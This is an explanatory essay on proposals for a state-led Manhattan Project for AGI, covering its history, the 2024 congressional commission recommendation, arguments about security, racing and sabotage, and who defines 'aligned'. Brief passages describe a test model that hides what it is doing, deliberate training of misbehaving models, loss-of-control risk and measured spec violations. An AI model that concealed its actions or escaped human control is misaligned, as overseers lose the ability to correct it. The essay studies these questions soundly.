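# Who would decide what "aligned" means in a Manhattan Project for AGI

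## What would a Manhattan-Project-style programme for AGI be?

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a proposed state-led programme that would put all of a country's most advanced AI development under one authority. It is named after the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The idea has circulated mostly in the United States, where supporters usually want to reach AGI before China does, or to keep a dangerous technology secure. No country has publicly set up such a programme.

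AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. A single system would qualify if it could draft a merger contract, repair a bank's payment software, design a drug trial and do most other desk work to a professional standard. Some writers, such as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, reserve the term for AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, such as a system that could outperform every member of a national laboratory's staff in their own speciality.

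Developers train these systems by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system's answers are good. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a spy who stole them could run it on his own computers without the developer knowing. A specification is the developer's written statement of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. It might, for example, tell the model to refuse to help anyone with nerve agents. A principal is a person or body whose instructions the developer builds the system to follow. An insurer that rents a model to answer its customers is a principal, but a stranger whose email the model reads is not.

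People use "aligned" for at least two different standards, so two systems can both work as intended and still respond differently to the same request. Suppose a governor asks a model to plan the postponement of an election he expects to lose. A system with intent alignment tries to do what the person instructing it wants, so it would write him the best plan it could. A system with value alignment acts on a set of values even when an instruction conflicts with them, so it would decline if those values included holding elections on time.

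### The wartime project

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 because its leaders feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. University groups had been working on the physics since 1939. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in the summer of 1942, and General Leslie Groves took command that September. He remained in charge until a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and factories at the start of 1947. The project cost about $2 billion, well over $30 billion at today's prices, and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium and plutonium. A much smaller laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the bombs. Groves protected the secret by telling each worker only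 what the job required. Most of the workforce did not know they were making a bomb, and most of the members of Congress who approved the money did not know what it was for. The Army tested a device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Within a month, after a small group of officials had advised President Truman on the bombs' use, the United States dropped two on Japan.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons everywhere in government rhetoric and press coverage, and cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But people who invoke the Manhattan Project mean different things by it. Some mean only the urgency and the money. Others mean the military command, the secrecy and the absence of any rival effort at home, and only they are describing a single programme.

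### The Commission's recommendation of November 2024

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on how the economic relationship with China affects American security. The commission can recommend laws but not make them. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners marked this as one of the ten most important of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve the report as a whole.

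They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a competent human in every field would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes something much closer to superintelligence. Congress could therefore fund the programme expecting a very capable digital workforce, and find that it had commissioned a system meant to outperform the best humans at everything.

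The commissioners named two steps for Congress. It would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", together with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority grades in American defence procurement, so a supplier such as a chipmaker would have to fill the programme's DX orders before its other orders, including those from commercial customers.

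The commissioners did not propose merging or closing any company, say which agency would run the programme, or set requirements for how the finished system should behave. Several companies racing each other on federal contracts would satisfy the proposal as written, but that arrangement would resemble the Manhattan Project in budget and urgency and hardly at all in structure.

### Three forms it could take

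A single programme here means one state-led effort that does all of a country's (or an alliance's) frontier AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse places this at the extreme end of the range of ways the US government might control AI, and examines how to make it safer without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable. The programme's legal form could vary a good deal.

The most direct form is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of the companies, including their weights, their chips and their staff's contracts. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Ackerman argued for this because a weapon of mass destruction should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. A president would probably need Congress to pass a law authorising it. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled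 that he had no authority to do so without legislation.

A merged consortium under defence contracts would leave the companies in private ownership but pool their researchers, computing power and weights. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government might create one using the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under that law, the executive can make a company take on work that it considers important for national defence, and the president can control how scarce materials, services and facilities reach the market. If the government placed one large contract for frontier development and then directed most of the country's advanced chips to it, no other developer could get enough computing power to train a competing model, even though no law forbade it. The result would look much like nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this, especially without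 approval from Congress or the courts.

The third possibility is a state laboratory, like the weapons laboratory the government built at Los Alamos. The government would hire the scientists, buy the chips and train its own model. This alone would only add another developer. The laboratory would become a single programme if the state also stopped the companies from working at the frontier, or hired away so many of their people and bought so much of their hardware that they dropped out.

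Any real programme would probably mix these. The wartime project did. The Army owned the sites, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos under contract. They formed one project because they all answered to Groves. An AGI programme would likewise need a chain of command that settles who may instruct the system, change its specification or stop it. An outsider could learn rather little about who heads that chain from knowing who owns the shares.

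### How things stand in December 2026

Nothing like this exists in the United States. Several private companies lead the field, and Gibbons describes chief executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "single individuals making consequential decisions" about which models to release. The Trump administration has shown little public interest in replacing them. In the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credited the country's lead to "the enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry" and to light regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced an accord with the industry on 29 September 2026, the vice president advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

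The Genesis Mission, an existing federal programme, is officially compared to the Manhattan Project and is easy to mistake for a Manhattan Project for AGI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Members of his administration also likened its scale to the Apollo programme's, according to McKenzie (2025) in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*. The Department of Energy, which descends from the wartime project and runs the national laboratories, leads the mission. Its goal, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

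That is a different goal from building AGI, and the funding reflects it. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported that several agencies were contributing, and $5 billion is a small fraction of what the wartime project cost in today's money. The money is also spread thinly. By October 2026 the first-year cohort had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 12 larger awards in that announcement totalled $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. One team will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, another will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it, and a third will work on designing enzymes. Universities, companies and national laboratories lead the projects separately.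 The projects use AI as a tool for science and will not produce a single shared system.

The title of that announcement points to another source of confusion. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers all AI, including systems as simple as spam filters. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces its definition to an existing statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according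 to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

Giella found that most officials comply, but that major departments' websites use both terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". When the Department of Energy announces awards to advance Super Intelligence, the money may be going to a project such as better mapping of geothermal reservoirs. The government's use of the capitalised term is not evidence that it is building superintelligence, which, as one lower-case word, still means AI far beyond human ability.

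### One product, one answer

Whatever its dangers, the present arrangement lets each company write its own specification, and nobody has to decide which company is right. If one company's model refuses a request, a competitor's may grant it. Congress could write "human-defined objectives" into its definition of AI without saying which humans, because each company can have its own set of objectives.

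A single programme would put the researchers, chips and weights under one chain of command, leaving the country with one frontier system and one specification for it. Somebody would have to write down whether the system helps a governor postpone his election, whose instructions it follows when two of its principals disagree, and what it refuses to do even for the president. Groves's engineers never had to deal with such a document because everyone on the Manhattan Project agreed on what a bomb was supposed to do. People disagree about what AGI should do, but a single programme would still need one answer.

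## Why do some people want one national programme, and what do others reply?

Supporters of a single programme accept the need for one answer because they think the alternative is worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made their fullest case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argued that start-ups cannot safely build superintelligence and that the US government will end up leading the work, perhaps through a joint venture with the AI companies and the firms that own the data centres. He also thinks an elected government, not a chief executive, should command such a system, but most of his reasons concern theft, speed and safety.

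Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson gave a systematic reply in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They asked what would change if the several Western projects became one, and concluded that nobody should be confident the change would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because it would concentrate power.

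### Protecting the weights from theft

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. He doubts any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Doing so would mean vetting researchers, watching them constantly, limiting their freedom to leave, and guarding the data centres against physical attack, and he thinks only a government can do all of this. Much of the rest of his case also depends on security. If China can steal an American model, the United States has no lead, and the American developer's safety precautions stop mattering because China will run the copy with whatever precautions it likes.

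Hadshar and Davidson agree that, other things being equal, one project would be harder to steal from. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be stronger. Some weak points, such as the number of employees, grow with a project's size, so a very large programme could have more of them than several companies combined. The government could also impose strict security on each company without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether merging would make theft by China less likely, but they are more hopeful that it would stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups.

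If several companies are secured separately, as they suggest, a spy will go to whichever is laxest, because he needs only one frontier model. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the original Manhattan Project, a single programme with famously strict secrecy, still leaked important information to the Soviet Union. It adds that extreme security could put off the best researchers, and that gathering everything in one place makes it easier to bomb. No outsider can know how a government-run AI laboratory would fare against a first-rate intelligence service, and the officials who would run it may not know either.

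### Less racing between companies

Suppose a company finds during testing that its new model sometimes hides what it is doing. The company would like three months to find out why, but a competitor will release a similar model in six weeks. Aschenbrenner worries that commercial pressure will make every company rush through problems like this, and that at least one will ignore safety altogether. A single national programme would face no domestic competitors.

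Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to reduce racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can compete with each other. Competition between companies also has some benefits, since rivals inspect each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A monopoly has less reason to do any of this. The government could restrain several companies through regulation, for instance by requiring approval before they train a much more capable model.

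That last point compares a single programme with well-regulated companies, although Washington in 2026 favours light regulation. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they could be wrong if regulation fails. But the officials who failed to regulate five companies would also run the merged one. A government good enough to run the programme well could probably regulate the companies well too.

### More projects, more chances of a bad one

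Another argument for a single programme is that more projects mean more chances of disaster. If each project independently has a 5% chance of building a misaligned system that does irreparable damage, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a related problem called the unilateralist's curse, in which several developers each judge for themselves what is safe and the least cautious one can determine the outcome for everybody.

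The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions are doubtful. It treats the projects' failures as independent, yet frontier companies train similar models by similar methods, so a flaw in the method could appear in all of them. If their failures coincided perfectly, five projects would carry the same 5% risk as one. The argument also assumes that a merged programme would still have a 5% risk. With everybody's chips, it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less safety research done, and if that pushed its risk above 23%, the country would have been safer with five projects. Finally, the argument assumes that one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, even when four well-behaved ones could help contain it. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and an American merger would not address the risk from projects in China.

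In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) give their rough opinion of how a US national project would change the risks compared with the present light regulation. They think it would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They expect the risk of losing control to stay high, and the risks of war and of permanent authoritarian rule to rise from medium to high. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Although they worry about misalignment more than almost anyone, they do not think that cutting the number of projects makes a national project acceptable. They would prefer an internationally agreed halt.

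### Pooled computing power and a longer lead

A single programme could train a much larger model than any one company can. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much larger in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year now. The Apollo programme took 0.8%, or $244 billion. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with four-fifths of the money going on chips that give 30% more computation per dollar each year. If the project ran all those chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

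They checked this a second way, by projecting Nvidia's American sales forward and assuming that one project took over most of the hardware. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their main estimate, which lies between the two results, is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the largest run when they made the estimate. It would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on power from gas-fired plants already due to open in 2027.

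| | Berg and Ho's estimate |
|---|---|
| Annual spending | $122 billion (Manhattan Project's share of GDP) to $244 billion (Apollo's) |
| Chips | 27 million H100 equivalents |
| Electricity | 7.4 gigawatts |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 |
| Time gained | About two years, or one year from pooling alone |

Berg and Ho acknowledge several possible problems. Developers normally do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and money cannot shorten these much. A war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply. A programme starting in December 2026 would also have missed about half of the three years in the first calculation. There is hardware to pool, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of the group's research.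 But much of the rest is already in use for other work its owners want done, and some of it is abroad.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to go faster so that it can slow down later. With an 18-month lead over China, it could spend six months checking that its systems were safe and still be a year ahead. Hadshar and Davidson accept this reasoning but doubt that merging the American projects would lengthen the lead. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by blockading Taiwan. A merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. And if politicians had justified the programme as a race against China, they would find it hard to stop for six months at the crucial moment, however far ahead they were.

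It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has loosened its export controls and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The Chinese government's private intentions could be quite different from its public ones. But if China is not racing, an American crash programme could start a race.

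### Whether China would let it finish

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think that a national programme would provoke sabotage. They picture a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. They expect China to act before the project produces a system that could dominate China or that nobody could control. China could disrupt training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They want governments to make it stable, for example by agreeing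 on how each side would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the supporters' own assumptions. If the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and want above all to survive, China would have good reason to spy on an American programme or attack it. Successful spying would erase the American lead, but if American security stopped the spying, an attack would be the main option left. Better protection of the weights, the strongest reason for having one programme, would therefore make war more likely.

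They see three ways out of this, none of which helps the supporters:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. But China could watch its electricity use, its chip purchases and the movements of its researchers.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But that would require a very close race, with no spare months for safety.

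Katzke and Futerman also argue that a country should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it does not. They reject the common view that racing is best whatever the rival does. In their model, both countries score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. They give an example of how mistrust can lead a country to race. If American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which they consider just as bad, they will build it. If inspections could cut the 20% to 5%, they should prefer to wait.

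Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but are less sure it would lead to an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

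Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. Someone who expects gradual progress, with China never far behind, has less reason to fear an attack and also less reason to want a crash programme.

### Safety decisions under wartime urgency

Aschenbrenner expects one especially dangerous year, in which AI systems do most of the research and the situation changes every week. He imagines officials looking at safety tests that they no longer fully understand. They could delay the next training run by three months to be surer, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. He argues that ordinary regulation would be far too slow and that start-ups are not serious enough to handle such a situation. He is not confident that a government would cope, but he thinks the companies would do worse.

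But wartime urgency also changes how much risk people accept. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who see defeat by a rival as intolerable might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the system. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that.

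A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* compares the problem with the wartime project. Early in that project, the physicists' main unknowns were how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast they could separate it. Once they had both numbers, they could work out the schedule by dividing the first by the second. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a new AI system, because researchers have no comparable theory of how to build an aligned one. An official with a large budget and a deadline would therefore not know what to spend the money on.

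Katzke and Futerman add that an AI could defeat every other country's forces only if it had improved very suddenly, since otherwise rivals would have had time to catch up. Safety methods tested on weaker systems are also most likely to fail when improvement is sudden. Officials would therefore know least about what they had built in the situation that seems to call most urgently for a wartime programme.

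Aschenbrenner says his argument holds whichever administration is in office. Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded, noting that the Trump administration has said it intends to achieve global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A single chain of command lets one person order a pause, but that person might not want to, and no government has yet faced the choice.

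### Building dangerous models early, to study them

The economist Samuel Hammond wants a state project for a different reason, which is to study dangerous models in isolation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he proposed that the government build models far more powerful than companies could yet afford, including ones it had reason to think were dangerous. Researchers would study them in government data centres with no connection to outside networks. They could also deliberately train some models to behave badly to learn what failure looks like, which companies have little reason to pay for. If the models turned out to be uncontrollable, the government would have hard evidence for stopping.

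Hammond's plan would centralise only the most dangerous development and leave most of the industry alone. He sorts AI work into three levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Companies could carry on with ordinary products. To build models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, then the best available, they would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. They could do the largest and riskiest training runs only inside the government's data centres. The project would also let academic researchers study the insides of large models, and would provide computers for the government to train models for its own use.

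An experiment like this suits a government better than a race does, since governments often pay for research with no commercial use. But the programme would create the systems that people fear, years early, and thieves would want their weights more than any others. Hammond accepts that it might produce an unfriendly superintelligence and would rather meet one under controlled conditions, but the experiment would itself be the test of whether those conditions hold.

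His cost estimate is also out of date. In 2023 he thought several billion dollars would put the government well ahead of the companies. By mid-2025, Berg and Ho valued the AI training hardware already in the United States at about $99 billion, so gaining that lead would now cost far more.

### Is it coming anyway?

Aschenbrenner's main claim is a prediction that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

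None of this had happened by December 2026, though the forecast covers another two years. Some of the technical developments that Aschenbrenner expected to lead up to it have arrived. He thought AI agents would begin to automate software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and Rendall and colleagues already describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. He also expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking into critical systems by itself. In August 2026 OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR each published an investigation of a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the administration has not yet responded as he predicted. Its best-known step that autumn was a voluntary accord with the companies.

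His argument from military importance to government control has a gap. Armies cannot fight without electricity, steel or jet engines, yet private firms make all three. The government buys what it needs and keeps secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception. AGI could follow the usual pattern if a model needs a lot of secret work before it is useful in war, or the nuclear one if a stolen model is ready to use. Which is true depends on systems that do not exist yet.

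Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that economics will reduce the field to one project. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both make money. Antitrust law discourages monopoly as well. They expect the government to be closely involved, but it could work through contracts with several companies.

### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about who should own the companies. Ackerman called for nationalisation in October, and when readers took this for a bailout, he replied that the owners should get nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to carry it out. He argues that the public cannot tell whether AI executives who warn of extinction mean it or are inflating their share prices, and has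 no reason to trust them either way. The Fifth Amendment would be an obstacle to seizure without payment, because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

Adam Thierer had argued the opposite in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls hard nationalisation, and soft versions such as share stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies in a competitive market try many ideas and learn which ones work, whereas under government ownership officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He expects innovation and free speech to suffer as a result. He would deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

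Supporters and opponents do not divide simply into left and right. Thierer was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and partly to reports that senior Trump officials had discussed government stakes with OpenAI and Anthropic. In July Mike Masnick mocked Republicans over the same idea in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026).

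Ackerman is right that outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the companies, but they would see even less of a secret government programme. Compulsory audits would address the problem more directly. Thierer's argument works well for products whose failures a company can survive and learn from, but less well for a system whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover and learn.

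The government would not create a single programme just by taking stakes in AI companies or confiscating them. Even if it owned every large AI company, the companies could keep competing until somebody decided to merge them.

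## Why is "aligned" not a purely technical target?

A Manhattan Project for AGI would face two problems that are both called alignment: how to make a system reliably meet a standard, and which standard it should meet. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) calls these the technical and normative parts of the problem. Finding a way to stop a model from deceiving its testers is technical progress, whoever the model works for. Whether the model should deceive an enemy general on its owner's behalf is a normative question that no experiment can answer.

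Some engineers hope to finish the technical part first and then load in whatever values people choose. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, calls this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Developers often train systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories based on maximising something, such as total happiness, better than it suits rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. The training method may therefore favour some values before anyone has discussed them. Gabriel was writing before companies began training models on written principles, which can include prohibitions, so the difficulty may be smaller now.

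Developers cannot avoid choosing values by having the system copy good human behaviour, because somebody must decide which humans it copies. Gabriel asks, for instance, whether the data should leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists. The choice of values is separate from the technical problem, even if it can wait until that problem is solved, as some people think.

### Six standards and one request

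Suppose an interior minister types "Keep Saturday's march out of the capital" into the national AGI system. Gabriel lists six things an AI system could be aligned with, and each could lead to a different response to that instruction.

If the AI aligns with her instructions, it does literally what she said and closes every road and railway line into the city, which keeps out ambulances and food lorries as well as the marchers. Hardly any researchers want this kind of literal obedience. Gabriel's own example is an AI that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles and never finishing the race.

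A system that aligns with the minister's expressed intentions would infer that she wants a quiet city centre and doesn't want to starve anyone. It would draft an order moving the march to a park in the suburbs. This is intent alignment, which is what many engineers mean by "aligned". But people can intend foolish or wicked things, and if the minister wants to crush the opposition, a system that understands her perfectly will help her do it more effectively.

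Revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour implies. She has allowed every march journalists ignored and banned every march they covered. The system infers that she minds the press coverage more than the marches, and looks for a way to keep journalists away. It could easily be wrong, since many preferences would explain the same behaviour. For example, the marches journalists covered may also have been the violent ones. Gabriel adds that behaviour is a poor guide to what people deserve, because people who have had hard lives often learn to want less.

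The system could instead follow the minister's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. If she knew that last year's ban doubled the size of the crowd, she would let the march go ahead, so the system plans for that and puts extra police in the side streets. But knowing more would not make her kinder, and she might also want a list of the organisers so that she could arrest them on Sunday.

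The minister's interests are what is best for her, whether she wants it or not. Unlawfully banning a march could put her in prison. She would knowingly take that risk, but a system that served her interests would tell her to leave the decision to a judge. What is good for the minister may be bad for the marchers. If the system is to serve everybody's interests, somebody has to decide how to trade them off, and whether animals and people not yet born count.

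Finally, the system could align with values and do what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". It would decline to move the march and offer to help the police protect it in a society that prizes free assembly, but it might help the minister ban the march in one that puts public order first. Gabriel prefers this standard because principles can combine the other standards, for example by letting the system follow the minister's intentions within limits that protect other people. He also recognizes that it is still hard to settle what the principles should be and who has the right to choose them.

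An engineer could build any of these six systems, test it thoroughly and truthfully report that it was aligned.

### The operator and everybody else

Most of those standards concern one person and one system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call these two possibilities direct alignment and social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others, and social alignment if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects.

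In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for as long as possible. It works, but it also makes the users more politically polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he cares about polarisation and had given the system too narrow a goal. The system lacks direct alignment because it doesn't do what he wants. In the other version, he finds out about the polarisation and carries on. The system is now directly aligned because it does what its operator wants, but it lacks social alignment because it harms people who never agreed to the experiment. The code and its effects could be identical in both versions, so an engineer could not tell them apart by examining only the software.

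Economists call such harms externalities. Korinek and Balwit want the balance of good and harm to be one that society would choose. This doesn't require eliminating every externality, since a system that puts some people out of work might still be worth having. But society often has no settled view, and there is no generally satisfactory way to combine everyone's rankings into one, so they fall back on a partial ordering, which can leave some outcomes unranked against each other. Suppose everyone prefers a working electricity grid to a blackout in either the north or the south, but people disagree about which blackout would be worse. A socially aligned system keeps the grid working if it can, but if it can't, the standard doesn't determine which blackout it should choose.

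A state programme would not necessarily close the gap between operator and society, even though a government is supposed to act for everyone. A minister can still want something different from the people marching in the street. An unselfish operator would not fully solve the problem either. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist becomes a dictator if his idea of what society wants differs from what it actually wants.

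### Why the bomb was simpler

Physicists measured the yield of the device they tested in July 1945 at roughly 20 kilotons of TNT. Some of the project's scientists wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before using it on a city, and others did not. Both groups could accept the same measurement, because the bomb would have exploded with the same force in either place. Its purpose was still up to the people who held it.

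Developers build at least some of an AGI's purposes into it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that artificial agents necessarily pursue some goal. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. Someone who rates a helpful reply to a minister above a refusal helps decide what the finished system will do for ministers. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire.

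Engineers can measure some properties of an AGI, such as how well it writes software, without deciding whom it should write software for, just as they can measure a bomb's explosive yield without deciding where to drop it. They could also try to leave people to decide all of the AGI's purposes, as the bomb's designers did, by building a system that only follows orders. But that makes intentions the standard for alignment, and it favours whoever gives the orders. A president who wanted to drop a bomb needed an aircrew willing to fly, whereas an obedient AGI could do much of the crew's work, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

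### What written specifications leave open

Companies try to settle these questions in their specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how much those documents leave undecided. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as national sovereignty and diplomatic cooperation. They then had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, an employee wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. They collected responses from twelve models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had a model score each response from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value.

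At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000. Ordinary users would see much less disagreement, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. Models from different companies can be expected to differ, but the five that OpenAI trained to follow the same specification also disagreed strongly on more than 26,000 requests, even after the researchers had thinned out similar ones.

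Zhang and colleagues then checked the five models against OpenAI's specification. All five responses broke the rules, or arguably did, for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests and 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. If five quite different responses all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, OpenAI tells its models both to assume that users mean well and to avoid enabling harm, but a model may be unable to do both when asked for information that could help either a researcher or a poisoner.

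Three AI models, each given the full specification, judged whether the responses complied. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. One parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote it. The OpenAI judge accepted the course because nothing in it was false, but the Anthropic judge found a violation on the grounds that omitting two established theories was itself inaccurate.

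Those models are now old, but judges still disagreed in late 2026. In *BMMS* (2026), which used only 40 test prompts, GPT-4o broke firm rules in its own specification on 22.5% of them according to a Google model and 42.5% according to an OpenAI model. But the judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so they disagreed less about which models behaved better than about how often a model broke a rule.

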